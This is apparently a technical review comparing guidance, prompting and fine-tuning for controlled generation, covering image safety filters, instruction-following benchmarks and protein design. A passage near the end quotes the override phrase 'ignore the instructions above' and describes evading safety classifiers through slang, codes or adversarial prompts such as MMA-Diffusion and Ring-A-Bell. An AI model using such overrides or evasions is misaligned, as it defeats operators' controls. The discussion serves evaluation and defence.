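NudeNet, a nudity detector, both steered STG and scored these pictures, so 92 percent is probably too favourable. For this reason, Na and colleagues also scored the pictures with a separate classifier. The violence results avoid this problem because CLIP steered STG and GPT-4o classified the pictures. At the strongest setting reported for each newer base model, STG raised the share classified as safe from 11 to 70 percent on FLUX, from 12 to 68 percent on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 4 to 77 percent on SDXL.

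Guiding the image directly gave worse image quality than STG. On harmless captions, safe data guidance worsened FID from 23.2 to 26.9, while STG improved it slightly to 22.0. Na and colleagues explain the difference with a two-dimensional example. Let $d$ be the distance from the safest point. The safety functions $e^{-d^2/2}$ and $e^{-d^4/2}$ rank all points in the same order, so they would have the same AUC, but the slopes of their logarithms have sizes $d$ and $2d^3$. At a distance of 2, the guidance force is therefore 16 with the second function instead of 2 with the first. Direct guidance with the misshapen function moved the samples well away from the correct distribution, and STG was less affected.

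Both forms of guidance did well at removing an artist's style, though the test used only 20 prompts. GPT-4o recognised Van Gogh in every picture from the unprotected model, in 30 percent (six pictures) under either form of guidance, and in 45 to 60 percent under the other methods.

Newer methods that use no classifier also fail on some prompts. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) adds a controller that sets how strongly a safeguard such as SLD or SAFREE acts at each step. Under an attack called MMA-Diffusion, the unprotected model produced nudity for 96 percent of prompts. SAFREE alone reduced this to 60 percent, and adding the controller reduced it to 17 percent. Rates from different papers are hard to compare. *Decoupled Safety Control* reports that SAFREE let through 28 percent of prompts from the Ring-A-Bell attack, far less than Na and colleagues found, but they note that they used a harder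 version of those prompts.

For forbidden content, the failure rate per image understates the risk because a determined user can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 8 percent chance of producing a forbidden image, ten attempts have a 57 percent chance of producing at least one. Guidance therefore also needs a filter that checks the finished images and was not used for steering.

### A procedure for checking compliance

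The following steps apply to any guided system, whether its condition is a hard rule or a matter of degree.

1. Write the condition as a program if possible. Otherwise, write instructions that a person could follow, and have two people label the same 200 outputs. If they often disagree, the condition is too vague to measure.
2. Compare the automatic judge with those labels, counting missed failures and false alarms separately. If a judge misses one unsafe image in five and flags 8 percent of all images, all correctly, the real share is 10 percent.
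3. Decide how strict the rule is before testing. JSON with other text around it may or may not count. Outputs that are empty, cut off or too slow should count as failures.
4. Test many prompts with at least five seeds, including prompts written to break the rule. Report the rate for each rule as well as the average, and how much the rates vary between seeds.
5. Compare the steering score with the verdict of an independent judge, as when tuning $s$. Then look at the 20 highest-scoring outputs, where gaming is easiest to see.
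6. Compare variety and quality with unguided outputs from the same prompts and seeds. A set of nearly identical outputs can have a perfect satisfaction rate.
7. Work out how much a clean result proves. If none of $n$ independent outputs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95 percent confidence. No failures in 300 outputs is compatible with a rate of 1 percent, or 10,000 failures in a million outputs.
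8. In use, check every output, limit the number of retries, and return an error or a fixed reply when the limit is reached. Record how often the filter rejects an output, because a sudden rise usually means that the prompts or the model have changed.

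## Guidance compared with prompting

Prompting takes the least effort, so most people will try it first. The comparison with guidance matters most for text, because image generators already combine the two. Two studies have compared guided and prompted text models directly. In one, people rated the prompted models higher. In the other, classifiers rated the best guided model about as high as the prompted models on sentiment and much higher on topic. Both studies used models from 2023 or earlier.

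### Human ratings of small models

In 2024, Ashok and Póczos ran their benchmark on 7-billion-parameter language models from the Mistral, Falcon and MPT families. They used each method to continue 50 opening texts per task, or 20 for the topic task. Three paid workers rated each output from 1 to 10 for how well it met the condition. The prompts were plain requests such as "Make the output nontoxic", and nobody tried to improve them. Ashok also wrote continuations as a human baseline.

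The table gives average ratings for Mistral Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral. The unsteered scores for toxicity and tone come from the version without instruction tuning.

| Method | Not toxic | Positive | World news | Sensational | Exciting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writer | 7.92 | 8.04 | 7.84 | 7.24 | 7.44 |
| Prompt | 7.86 | 8.11 | 7.89 | 7.20 | 7.53 |
| Prompt with two examples | 7.72 | 7.69 | 7.72 | 7.04 | 7.55 |
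| FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.49 | 7.14 | 7.18 | 6.97 |
| NeuroLogic A\*esque | 7.48 | 7.53 | 7.21 | 6.93 | 7.03 |
| No steering | 6.48 | 7.26 | 6.79 | 7.08 | 6.76 |
| Average standard deviation | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

FUDGE scored 0.51 points below the plain prompt on toxicity and 0.62 below on tone. Whether these gaps could be chance depends on what the standard deviations in the last row measure, which Ashok and Póczos do not specify. If they measure the uncertainty of each method's average, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 0.6 for toxicity and 0.7 for tone, and both gaps could be chance. If they measure how much individual outputs varied, the standard error of a difference over 50 outputs is only about 0.1, and both gaps are very unlikely to be chance.

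In all three model families, the better of the two prompts beat every guided system on both toxicity and tone. This consistency makes the result less likely to be due to chance than if it had appeared in only one family. For Falcon and MPT, however, only the prompted models had instruction tuning.

On either reading, the smaller gaps don't establish whether the prompt did better or worse than the human writer on toxicity or tone, or whether NeuroLogic beat FUDGE. On sensationalism, even the human writer scored only 0.16 above no steering, so that task provides little evidence about any method.

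Guidance was at a disadvantage because Ashok and Póczos chose its settings from a few outputs on the sentiment task, which the first author scored. Guidance was also slow. On a task of writing ironic two-sentence stories, FUDGE took 14 hours to produce five stories, and NeuroLogic had not finished one after 24 hours, so neither has a score. A plain prompt scored 7.65 for irony, compared with 7.91 for the human writer.

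As printed in the appendix, the prompts with examples for excitement and irony read "Make the output" and omit the adjective. The model would have had to infer the condition from two examples, which may be why this type of prompt scored only 7.18 for irony. It still had the highest score for excitement.

### Rules that defeated every method

The same benchmark included 13 structural rules, which a program checked. The table gives success rates for Mistral Instruct on one of the five sets of opening texts. Reranking generates several texts and keeps the one that scores best.

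| Rule | Reranking | Prompt | NeuroLogic A\*esque |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 words | 2% | 78% | 8% |
| Exactly 5 words | 2% | 12% | 3% |
| Exactly 10 words | 0% | 14% | 9% |
| Exactly 1 sentence | 6% | 88% | 50% |
| Exactly 2 sentences | 62% | 92% | 100% |
| Exactly 1 noun | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Exactly 2 verbs | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No pronouns | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Prompting did far better than NeuroLogic on word limits, but slightly worse when the rule allowed two or three sentences. Exact word counts were hard for both. Every method failed on the noun and verb rules in all five sets of texts.

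Those zeros may have more to do with the checking program than with the models. The prompted model avoided pronouns 100 percent of the time on all five sets, even when continuing short stories about people. A program that failed to recognise most nouns, verbs and pronouns would produce the same pattern, because it would find no texts with exactly one noun or two verbs and would classify nearly every text as having no pronouns. The results on word and sentence counts are more reliable because they don't depend on recognising parts of speech.

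### Twelve systems, three judges

Lorandi and Belz ran published systems on four sets of opening texts with three random seeds. They used three classifiers to check whether each output had the requested sentiment or topic. With 7,231 openings, two sentiments and three seeds, most systems produced about 43,000 texts for the sentiment test. The scores below are the average share of texts that the three classifiers accepted. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations across seeds, sets of openings and classifiers.

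| System | How it steers | Sentiment | Topic | Memory | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Fine-tuning | 92.6% (0.5) | 84.3% (3.1) | 6.6 GB | 0.35 |
| DisCup | Trained prefix | 91.5% (2.1) | – | 5 GB | 0.5 |
| GeDi | Guidance | 91.2% (7.3) | 84.0% (2.9) | 9.4 GB | 2.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | Prompt | 90.7% (2.9) | 55.6% (6.3) | 138 GB | 1.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | Prompt with examples | 82.1% (8.7) | 51.1% (10.6) | 138 GB | 2.4 |
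| Falcon 40B | Prompt | 79.8% (1.9) | 45.9% (5.3) | 84 GB | 1.4 |
| Falcon 40B | Prompt with examples | 65.8% (10.2) | 39.0% (3.7) | 84 GB | 3 |
| PPLM | Guidance | 73.8% (1.2) | 72.1% (9.7) | 1.5 GB | 12–37 |
| BOLT | Biases fitted to each text | 63.6% (1.8) | – | 3.7 GB | 23 |
| CAT-PAW | Guidance | 61.1% (1.6) | 62.0% (8.7) | 3 GB | 12–15 |
| DExperts | Guidance | 50.4% (0.8) | – | 9.2 GB | 0.2 |

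Prior CTG and DisCup both learn a prefix, a set of vectors placed at the start of a small GPT-2 model's input to steer it. DisCup uses a classifier to train its prefix but does not need the classifier to generate text. CTRL, an older model trained from scratch to follow control codes, reached 40.6 percent on topic.

Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialised techniques consistently outperform general-purpose language models. Their sentiment results do not support "consistently", because Llama 2 with a plain prompt scored higher than PPLM, BOLT, CAT-PAW and DExperts, and came within two points of the best system.

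The lowest scores, those of DExperts and Multi CTG, are almost exactly what a system would get by ignoring the request. Each opening received one positive and one negative request, so a system that wrote the same kind of text both times would match half of them, and DExperts matched almost exactly half. Multi CTG, a fine-tuned system for controlling sentiment and topic together, matched the requested sentiment 50.1 percent of the time, the topic (one of four) 24.9 percent of the time, and the combination (one of eight) 12.5 percent of the time. Lorandi and Belz ran each system's published code as a black box, so the steering may never have taken effect in these two cases. Ashok and Póczos found that DExperts raised Mistral's toxicity rating from 6.48 to 7.22, which suggests that the method works when it runs properly.

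#### Spread across judges, seeds and examples

GeDi's large standard deviation on sentiment comes from disagreement among the judges. Two of them accepted 95.0 and 97.6 percent of its texts, while the third accepted only 81.0 percent. Under any one judge, GeDi's results varied by only about a point. The third judge had a recall of just 73 percent on a standard set of reviews, so it missed many that had the target sentiment. The developers of Prior CTG also built that judge, which may have helped their system. A majority vote of the three judges raises GeDi's score to 97.4 percent and puts it in first place.

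Llama 2's instability when prompted with examples, by contrast, appears under every judge, with standard deviations of 8 to 10 points. Adding two examples to the prompt lowered both large models' scores on sentiment and topic and usually made the results less stable. The guided systems take no instructions or examples, so they cannot fail in this way.

#### Keywords and combined conditions

In the keyword test, each text had to include four given words, such as "meteor, planet, satellite, astronaut". C BART, a fine-tuned model that inserts and replaces words to fit the keywords, included all four every time and took 0.05 seconds per text. Llama 2 with a plain prompt included at least one keyword in 90 percent of texts but all four in only 28 percent. With examples in the prompt, it included all four in 18 percent, and its performance fell sharply on two of the four sets of openings. BOLT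 did no better than the plain prompt, including all four in 27 percent of texts, and took almost five minutes per text. C BART's texts scored lower on fluency than Llama 2's did with either prompt.

No system did well when a text had to have both a given sentiment and a given topic. Prior CTG met both conditions in 54 percent of texts, PPLM in 52 percent, and Llama 2 with a plain prompt in 48 percent. PPLM met the topic condition 87 percent of the time but the sentiment condition only 60 percent. Zaib and Alhazmi say that prompts for several attributes often produce conflicts, where the text achieves one attribute at the expense of another. The Prior CTG and PPLM results suggest that this difficulty is not specific to prompting.

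#### The fall from published scores

Lorandi and Belz could compare eight of their results with those in the original papers, and five were lower. DExperts fell from 95.4 to 50.5 percent, BOLT from 80.1 to 64.9, Prior CTG from 99.7 to 91.6 on sentiment and from 97.8 to 89.7 on topic, and DisCup from 94.3 to 92.2. PPLM and CAT-PAW scored higher than their developers had reported. Across the eight pairs, the original and new scores were only weakly correlated (0.31), so the original papers would have been of little help in choosing a system.

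### Why the studies disagree

Ashok and Póczos gave every method a model of the same size, so their results bear on whether someone who already has an instruction-tuned model should prompt it or guide it, whereas Lorandi and Belz compared complete systems. GeDi's base model, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion parameters, while Llama 2 has 70 billion. GeDi matched Llama 2 on sentiment, which is impressive for guidance but doesn't show that guiding Llama 2 would beat prompting it.

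The classifiers used as judges probably explain much of the difference in topic scores. All three were trained on AG News, a collection of news articles sorted into world, sports, business, and science and technology. GeDi's developers also used AG News, whereas Llama 2 was given only the category name. A text can be about world events without resembling an AG News article in the "world" category. In the study by Ashok and Póczos, where people judged the texts, the prompted model scored 7.89 for world news and no guided system scored above 7.21.

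The topic scores of PPLM and CAT-PAW are also inflated. Lorandi and Belz tested the two systems only on science and technology, the easiest topic for every model, because neither had a setting for sports, business or world news.

The two studies also used different measures and had only one system in common, DExperts. An average rating rises when a good text gets slightly better, while a satisfaction rate depends only on how many texts pass.

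GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the prompted models from 2023. Prompting has improved with every generation of instruction-tuned models since then, so neither study can show whether guidance would add anything to a 2026 model.

### Sentiment on a continuous scale

*SENSESHIFT* (Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues, 2026) tested control over the exact intensity of sentiment, rather than only whether it was positive or negative. Each model had to replace one sentence of a story or review with a new sentence whose sentiment matched a random target between −1 and 1. VADER, a fast rule-based program, scored the new sentence. The table shows the results for stories. Error is the average distance between the score and the target, and the last column shows how often the new sentence matched the target's category (positive, neutral or negative).

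| Method | Model | Error | Correlation with target | Right category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.56 | 0.15 | 37% |
| Prompt | GPT-4o mini | 0.44 | 0.53 | 54% |
| Prompt | gpt-oss, 120 billion | 0.30 | 0.79 | 66% |
| Instruction tuning | Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.44 | 49% |
| Instruction tuning with sentiment tokens | Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.21 | 0.74 | 75% |
| Activation steering | Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.56 | 0.18 | 39% |
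| SenseShift | ModernBERT, 0.4 billion | 0.20 | 0.79 | 78% |

If the targets are spread evenly, a model that always wrote a neutral sentence would have an error of 0.5. Prompting the smallest model therefore gave practically no control over intensity. Activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the network's internal numbers, didn't either. Tuning helped much more when the model received the target as a special token, with a separate token for each step of 0.1.

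SenseShift is a fine-tuned model that fills in masked words in sentences, each preceded by the same kind of sentiment token. The study did not test classifier guidance, but its results are useful for judging how finely a prompt can control a text.

VADER labelled SenseShift's training data and also scored the outputs, so the tuned models had learned VADER's scale, which the prompted models had not been trained on. Correlation is a fairer measure here because a model can score well on it while using a consistently different scale. SenseShift and the prompted 120-billion-parameter model had the same correlation on stories (0.79), and the prompted model's was slightly higher on reviews (0.74 against 0.71). When SenseShift was trained only on reviews, its correlation on stories fell to 0.62.

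Eight human annotators also saw little difference between SenseShift and the tuned Gemma model. They compared the two models' outputs on 100 documents and preferred SenseShift's sentiment in 31 percent of cases and Gemma's in 28 percent. Fine control of intensity by prompting thus seems to need a large model, though a small model can achieve it with training.

### How well current models follow prompts

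Current models follow instructions about style and content much better than rules about format. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on conversations in which the user states several requirements. On average, the models met 90.6 percent of the semantic requirements, such as keeping the persona of a tour guide, but only 37.5 percent of the format rules, such as putting a keyword at an exact position.

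Models fail more often when they must meet several requirements at once. On average, they met every format rule in 33 percent of tasks with one rule, 21 percent with two and 13 percent with three. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on format rules, met them all in 48.4 percent of tasks overall. Every task was possible, because Xu and colleagues kept only those that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had solved at least once in eight attempts. The semantic tasks had 6.8 requirements on average, and the models met all of a task's requirements 53 to 77 percent of the time. Newer models have come out since, so the exact rates will soon be out of date.

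Prompting does not always use less compute per output than guidance. Letting Qwen3.5 27B reason before answering raised its score on the format tasks from 22 to 38 percent, but its responses grew from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. Guidance with GeDi, by comparison, made GPT-2 XL about 60 percent slower.

The kind of rule matters as much as the number of rules. In *IFHierBench* (2026), a test of seven models, four of the five rules that models broke most often involved numbers, including counts of characters, words and sentences. Exact character length was especially hard. The paper suggests this may be because IFEval, a popular benchmark of instruction-following, checks word counts but not exact character length, so models have had less training on character length. *LIFT* (2026) found that leading models were close to perfect on document structure and the number of emojis, but much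 more uneven on lists, tables, code snippets and letter case. On code snippets, Kimi K3 scored 0.98 and three other leading models scored between 0.73 and 0.83. A model's average score over many rules is therefore a poor guide to how well it will follow a particular one.

Scores on these benchmarks also depend on the judge. When Xu and colleagues changed the model that judged the semantic requirements, scores moved by 7 points on average, although the models' ranking hardly changed. A user who compares a prompted model with a guided one should use the same judge for both.

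### Sensitivity to wording

Llama 2 70B Chat, the strongest prompted model in Lorandi and Belz's comparison, is very sensitive to wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a review of research on this problem, cites a 2024 test in which the model's best prompt scored 45 percentage points higher than its worst, which scored 9 percent. Lorandi and Belz used two kinds of prompt per task, so different wording could have moved Llama 2 well up or down their table. The review also cites a study of 20 models in which paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

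*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how reliably 46 models follow instructions when prompts change slightly. It tested them on ten similar versions of each of 541 IFEval prompts and counted a success only if the model passed all ten. GPT-5, the most reliable model, scored 95.9 percent on the original prompts and about 78 percent on this stricter test. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell by more than half.

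The drop overstates the effect of wording. Some versions changed the requirement, for example from at least 400 words to around 450, and others added an instruction. Passing ten tests is also harder than passing one, even if wording makes no difference. A model that failed at random 4.1 percent of the time would pass all ten versions in only about 66 percent of cases. GPT-5 passed all ten in 78 percent, so its failures must have clustered in certain tasks. That figure is a useful estimate of how often a group of users with similar requests would all get what they asked for, but it doesn't separate the effect of wording from ordinary randomness.

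In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Dong and colleagues varied the text length they requested from Qwen3-8B in steps of ten words. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many more texts fail. The most effective remedy they tried was generating several answers and choosing among them by rejection sampling. This made Qwen3-4B more reliable than Llama 3.3 70B, which had been the most reliable open model in their test.

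Newer models are still sensitive to prompt wording. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how structurally novel a model's outputs are, tried five rewordings of its prompt. Mistral Large 4 scored 5.16 with the original wording and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the others. It was the most sensitive model tested, and each score is an average of only ten responses, so some of the difference may be chance.

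*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) tested 132,000 prompt variants and reports that those with high scores also tended to give more consistent results. Precise technical terms and explicit instructions about what to do made prompts more robust, and rewriting prompts this way reduced the variance in code generation by up to 40.7 percent. The link between high scores and low variance may be partly arithmetic, since a success rate near 100 percent has little room to vary.

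### Instructions in long conversations

Later text in a conversation can weaken the effect of an instruction given at the start, but current models mostly keep following it over a few turns. Xu and colleagues found no decline in instruction-following between four and ten user turns, and the models followed rules from the opening message as often as rules from the latest one.

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) found much the same for seven models over 3 to 12 turns. On average, 90.9 percent of answers both completed the task and kept to the original rule at turn 3, and 90.0 percent did so at turn 12. Individual models ranged from 62.4 to 100 percent. The lowest was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led on format rules in ComplexIF, so success on one test of instruction-following does not guarantee success on another.

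In a separate copy of each conversation, Zhu and Yuan also asked the models to restate the rule. In 88.6 percent of the failures, the model could still restate it. Asking a chatbot whether it remembers an instruction is therefore a poor way to check whether it will follow it.

Longer conversations are harder. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, simulated conversations of 50 turns with ten open models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. They took their rules from real chats, such as avoiding pronouns or writing as if to a child. The average drop in accuracy between the first and last turns depended on how the rules arrived:

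| Rules in the conversation | Average drop by turn 50 |
|---|---|
| One rule, given at the start | 26% |
| Three rules, given at the start | 38% |
| Up to three rules, added one at a time | 63% |

The accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the 11 models, fell by up to 12 percent with one rule and up to 40 percent with rules added over time. When the user replaced an old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its starting level and then fell faster than before. For models with a short memory, some of the loss occurred because the program dropped the oldest part of a conversation that became too long, and that part could include the rule.

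*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) proposes that such drift occurs because each new token draws on more earlier tokens as the text grows, so the trace of the prompt in the model's internal state fades. Increasing the model's attention to the instruction as the text grew improved compliance but also made the model repeat the instruction in its output. In conversations, this gradual increase worked no better than a constant boost of the same average size. Ordinary users can get a similar benefit by repeating the important rules from time to time.

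### What guidance adds to a prompt

Users can tune guidance by changing a number, $s$, whereas in a prompt they have to rely on words such as "slightly" and "very", whose effect differs between models and can change with the rest of the sentence. With a sentiment classifier, raising $s$ makes a text more likely to count as positive, but not necessarily more enthusiastic. To get a sentiment score of 0.4, the user would need a classifier that recognises texts with scores near 0.4.

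In a chatbot, the operator's instructions and the user's message reach the model as one sequence of tokens, so a user can write "ignore the instructions above" and sometimes succeed. A user's message can't change a guidance classifier, which runs as a separate program with fixed weights and adjusts the model's predictions after the model has processed the message. Users can still get around the classifier by asking for content in a form it misclassifies, such as slang or a code, or by writing a request that makes acceptable continuations so unlikely that guidance can't raise their probability enough. Some hostile prompts got past the image safeguard that Na and colleagues tested.

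Guidance also acts on every token, so its effect need not weaken as the instruction gets further back in the conversation. This could be an advantage in long conversations, but it is untested because none of the three conversation benchmarks includes a guided system. A classifier trained on short texts might become unreliable after 50 turns.

### What guidance lacks

Closed interfaces usually rule guidance out. Their users can still generate several answers and select one with a classifier of their own.

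Users can also prompt for any condition they can put into words, such as an explanation suited to a nervous first-time pilot, and have the result seconds later. Guidance first needs a classifier for that condition. The labelling procedure of Ashok and Póczos can build one from a short description, but the effort makes little sense for a single request. ComplexIF's semantic tasks have almost seven requirements each, and guidance would need a classifier for every one.

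Prompted models can also plan. A model that reasons before answering can choose a structure that satisfies all the requirements and check a draft against them. Guided decoding can only make each possible next token more or less likely, based on a forecast of how the text will turn out.

Guidance and prompting can be combined, since a program can guide a model whose prompt already states the condition. Instruction tuning alone did not help FUDGE, whose toxicity rating was 7.38 on the original Mistral and 7.35 on Mistral Instruct. But neither head-to-head study reports testing an instruction-tuned model with both the request and the guidance, although someone with access to the model's probabilities would probably combine them today.

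## Guidance compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning needs its extra computation during training, while guidance adds some to every output. Even so, both methods can aim at the same distribution.

### One target, two ways to pay

Fine-tuning with a reward $r$ usually looks for the model $q$ with the highest average reward minus a KL penalty, whose weight is $\alpha$. Wang, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization*, prove that a discrete diffusion model with a perfectly flexible network would end up drawing from

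$$q^*(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\alpha}$$

If the reward is $\log p(y \mid x)$, this is the tilted distribution with $s = 1/\alpha$, so halving the penalty weight $\alpha$ has the same effect as doubling the guidance strength $s$.

The proof also gives the rate at which the fine-tuned model should jump from one unfinished sequence $x$ to another, $\tilde x$:

$$R^*_t(x, \tilde x) = R_t(x, \tilde x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{V_t(\tilde x) - V_t(x)}{\alpha}\right)$$

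Here $V_t$ is the value function, the forecast of the reward used in exact guidance. With $\alpha = 1$ and the reward above, this is the formula that Nisonoff and colleagues use for guidance on discrete sequences. Guidance trains a separate network to make the forecast and multiplies the model's rates at every step, whereas fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights until it produces the multiplied rates itself.

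Both methods reach this target only with perfect networks and perfect training, and they fall short in different ways. Wang and colleagues point out that guidance slows generation, that the forecasts can be hard to learn, and that the Taylor approximation that makes discrete guidance practical has no theoretical guarantee. Fine-tuning avoids these problems but can damage what the base model already does well.

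Supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on good examples, doesn't have this target. It moves the model towards the examples, and how far depends on how long training lasts.

For text, the comparison goes back at least to 2022. *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* steered a continuous diffusion model on six control tasks that year. Its method almost doubled the success rate of earlier methods and was competitive with fine-tuned models. The drawbacks came from the diffusion model, which had a higher perplexity, generated text much more slowly and took longer to train. In the 2026 re-test by Lorandi and Belz, a fine-tuned system came first on sentiment, and a guided one was about a point behind.

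### Two proteins and 200 labels

Biology laboratories often have only a few hundred measurements. *Steering Generative Models with Experimental Data for Protein Fitness Optimization* (Yang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well guidance and fine-tuning work with so little data. The test proteins were TrpB, an enzyme in which 15 positions could vary, and CreiLOV, a fluorescent protein in which all 119 could. Fitness meant activity for TrpB and brightness for CreiLOV.

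The fine-tuned model in the comparison used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of outputs without a separate reward model. DPO starts from the target distribution $q^*$ and solves it for the reward, which gives $r(x) = \alpha \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$ plus a constant. It then assumes that the chance of preferring output $x_w$ to output $x_l$ depends on the difference between their rewards, where the constant cancels. The training penalty for a pair in which $x_w$ is better is

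$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\alpha \log\frac{q(x_w)}{p(x_w)} - \alpha \log\frac{q(x_l)}{p(x_l)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the fine-tuned model makes the better sequence twice as likely as the base model does, and the worse one half as likely, the difference between the logarithms is $\log 4$. At $\alpha = 1$, this corresponds to preferring the better sequence four times out of five.

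The DPO formula requires the probability of a whole sequence. An autoregressive model can compute this exactly, but a diffusion model can't, so versions of DPO for diffusion models rely on approximations. This is probably why Yang and colleagues applied DPO to a protein language model and guidance to diffusion models.

The team trained all the base models on natural relatives of each protein. They then gave each steering method 200 sequences with fitness values, and repeated the experiment with ten different sets of 200. Each steered model generated 200 new sequences. The team estimated the fitness of these sequences with a predictor trained on about 76,000 measurements for TrpB and 6,800 for CreiLOV, and did not make or test the new proteins in a lab.

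Stronger steering raised fitness but reduced diversity, so Yang and colleagues tried several strengths and compared the fitness each method reached at a given diversity. Most guided diffusion models did better than the language model fine-tuned with DPO. DPO worked poorly on CreiLOV, and on TrpB it steered well at only one of the settings tried. The best guidance methods were classifier guidance with a noise-aware classifier and DAPS, which needs only a classifier of finished sequences.

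The team also simulated a laboratory campaign. In each round, they generated 100 sequences, obtained their fitness from the predictor and retrained an ensemble of ten classifiers on all results so far. They guided each new sequence with a classifier drawn at random from the ensemble, so sequences on which the classifiers disagreed could also be generated. Guidance again reached higher average and maximum fitness than DPO, and the best sequences had higher fitness with the ensemble than with a single classifier.

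Guidance also took less compute and was simpler to run. Each guidance experiment took minutes, and training a diffusion base model took less than an hour on one GPU. Training the language models took several hours, but that is the time for the base models, not for DPO. Classifier guidance required tuning only its strength, while DPO had several settings to tune and needed close monitoring during training.

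Yang and colleagues could not establish whether classifier guidance or DAPS was better, because the results depended so heavily on the guidance strength. In a real campaign, the best strength would usually be unknown, and testing each value would use up laboratory measurements.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the team guided diffusion models but fine-tuned a language model, so the gap may come partly from the type of model. The 200 labelled sequences also came from one of the guided diffusion models, which gave its classifier especially relevant training data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have improved DPO. The study is good evidence for choosing a guided diffusion model when labels are scarce, but weaker evidence that guidance beats fine-tuning on the same model.

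### Guidance and DRAKES on the same base models

Wang and colleagues developed DRAKES, which fine-tunes a discrete diffusion model by sending the gradient of the reward back through the sampling steps. Since a gradient can't pass through sampled tokens, DRAKES replaces each one with a blend of tokens dominated by one of them, and the blend changes smoothly with the weights. Training repeats these steps:

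1. Generate a batch of sequences with the current weights, using blends in place of single tokens.
2. Score the finished sequences with the reward model and subtract the KL penalty.
3. Backpropagate the result through the later sampling steps and update the weights.

They tested it on two tasks. In the first, a model generated 200-letter DNA sequences that should increase the activity of a gene in a liver cell line. In the second, a model generated protein sequences that should fold into a given three-dimensional backbone. A protein sequence succeeded if it was predicted to be more stable than the natural protein and its predicted structure lay within 2 ångströms of the backbone. In both tasks, one reward model steered the generation and another scored the results. For the DNA task, a third classifier predicted whether the cell's machinery could reach the sequence, which is necessary for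 the DNA to have any effect.

In June 2026, Dou and colleagues tested gradient-informed logit correction (GILC), their method of guidance with an ordinary reward model, on the same tasks. One version uses the reward's gradient, and the other uses only its value. The table gives averages over three seeds:

| Method | DNA: predicted activity | DNA: judged accessible | Protein: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
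| Base model | 0.17 | 1.5% | 34.4% |
| Classifier guidance | 3.30 | 0.0% | 34.7% |
| Classifier-free guidance | 5.04 | 92.1% | 1.3% |
| DRAKES | 5.61 | 92.5% | 78.6% |
| GILC, with gradient | 7.04 | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| GILC, without gradient | 5.21 | 84.0% | 69.8% |

The classifier guidance row is a poor test of the method. The program gave the reward model an estimate of the clean sequence instead of using a noise-aware classifier, and Dou and colleagues attribute the poor scores to this. They took the figures for classifier guidance, classifier-free guidance and DRAKES mainly from earlier work, and these figures match the original DRAKES results.

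Classifier-free guidance did well on DNA but failed on proteins. For the DNA task, it had about 700,000 measured sequences to train on. The protein data covered only a few hundred backbones, too few for the conditional model to generalize to new ones. DRAKES and GILC used the same protein data only to train a reward model and kept what the base model had learned about folding.

GILC leads DRAKES by only 3.8 points on proteins (standard error about 1.5 over three seeds) and 2.7 points on DNA accessibility (standard error about 1.3). These results are better evidence that guidance can match fine-tuning on the same base model than that it can beat it. GILC needs 5 reward evaluations per generation step on DNA and 20 on proteins, while DRAKES needs none after training. GILC also needs its guidance strength tuned for each task. The best value found in the search was ten times as large for DNA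 as for proteins.

Some entries in the paper's protein table are inconsistent. A sequence must meet both conditions to count as a success, but the table lists a success rate of 54.7 percent for Best-of-20 when only 45.5 percent of its sequences met the stability requirement. Another method, TFG-Flow, has the same problem. The rows shown above don't have this inconsistency.

### Collisions and road edges

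Guidance and fine-tuning are easier to compare when a program can measure the constraint. *Improved Constrained Generation by Bridging Pretrained Generative Models* (Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues, 2026) studies ten bouncing balls that must stay in a box without overlapping, and cars that must merge into a single lane without colliding or leaving the road.

MBM++ combines fine-tuning with a kind of guidance. At each step, the frozen base model estimates the finished motion, and the program computes the gradient of the constraint violation at that estimate. A small trained network feeds the gradient into the base model as an extra input. The program also subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the output, as in guidance. Training adjusts the small network so that the combined prediction fits the real data. The researchers compared MBM++ with MPGD, an existing guidance method that they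 used without any training, and with MBM, which fine-tunes the whole model.

| Method | Balls overlapping | Fit to ball data | Cars off the road | Cars colliding | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.12% | −21.7 | 8.12% | 0.39% | 0.194 |
| MPGD, guidance only | 0.00% | −27.1 | 0.29% | 0.32% | 0.195 |
| MBM | 2.86% | −22.2 | – | – | – |
| MBM++ | 0.01% | −22.8 | 0.44% | 0.27% | 0.180 |

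The fit is a bound on the probability that the model gives to real data, and higher is better. Position error is the average distance between a car's true path and the closest of six predicted paths.

Guidance alone removed the overlaps completely and kept the most cars on the road, but its predictions were less realistic, fitting the ball data much worse than the base model's did. MBM++ removed nearly as many overlaps as guidance, kept most of the base model's fit, and had the lowest position error. Its predictions for the cars were slightly less varied than those of the other two models.

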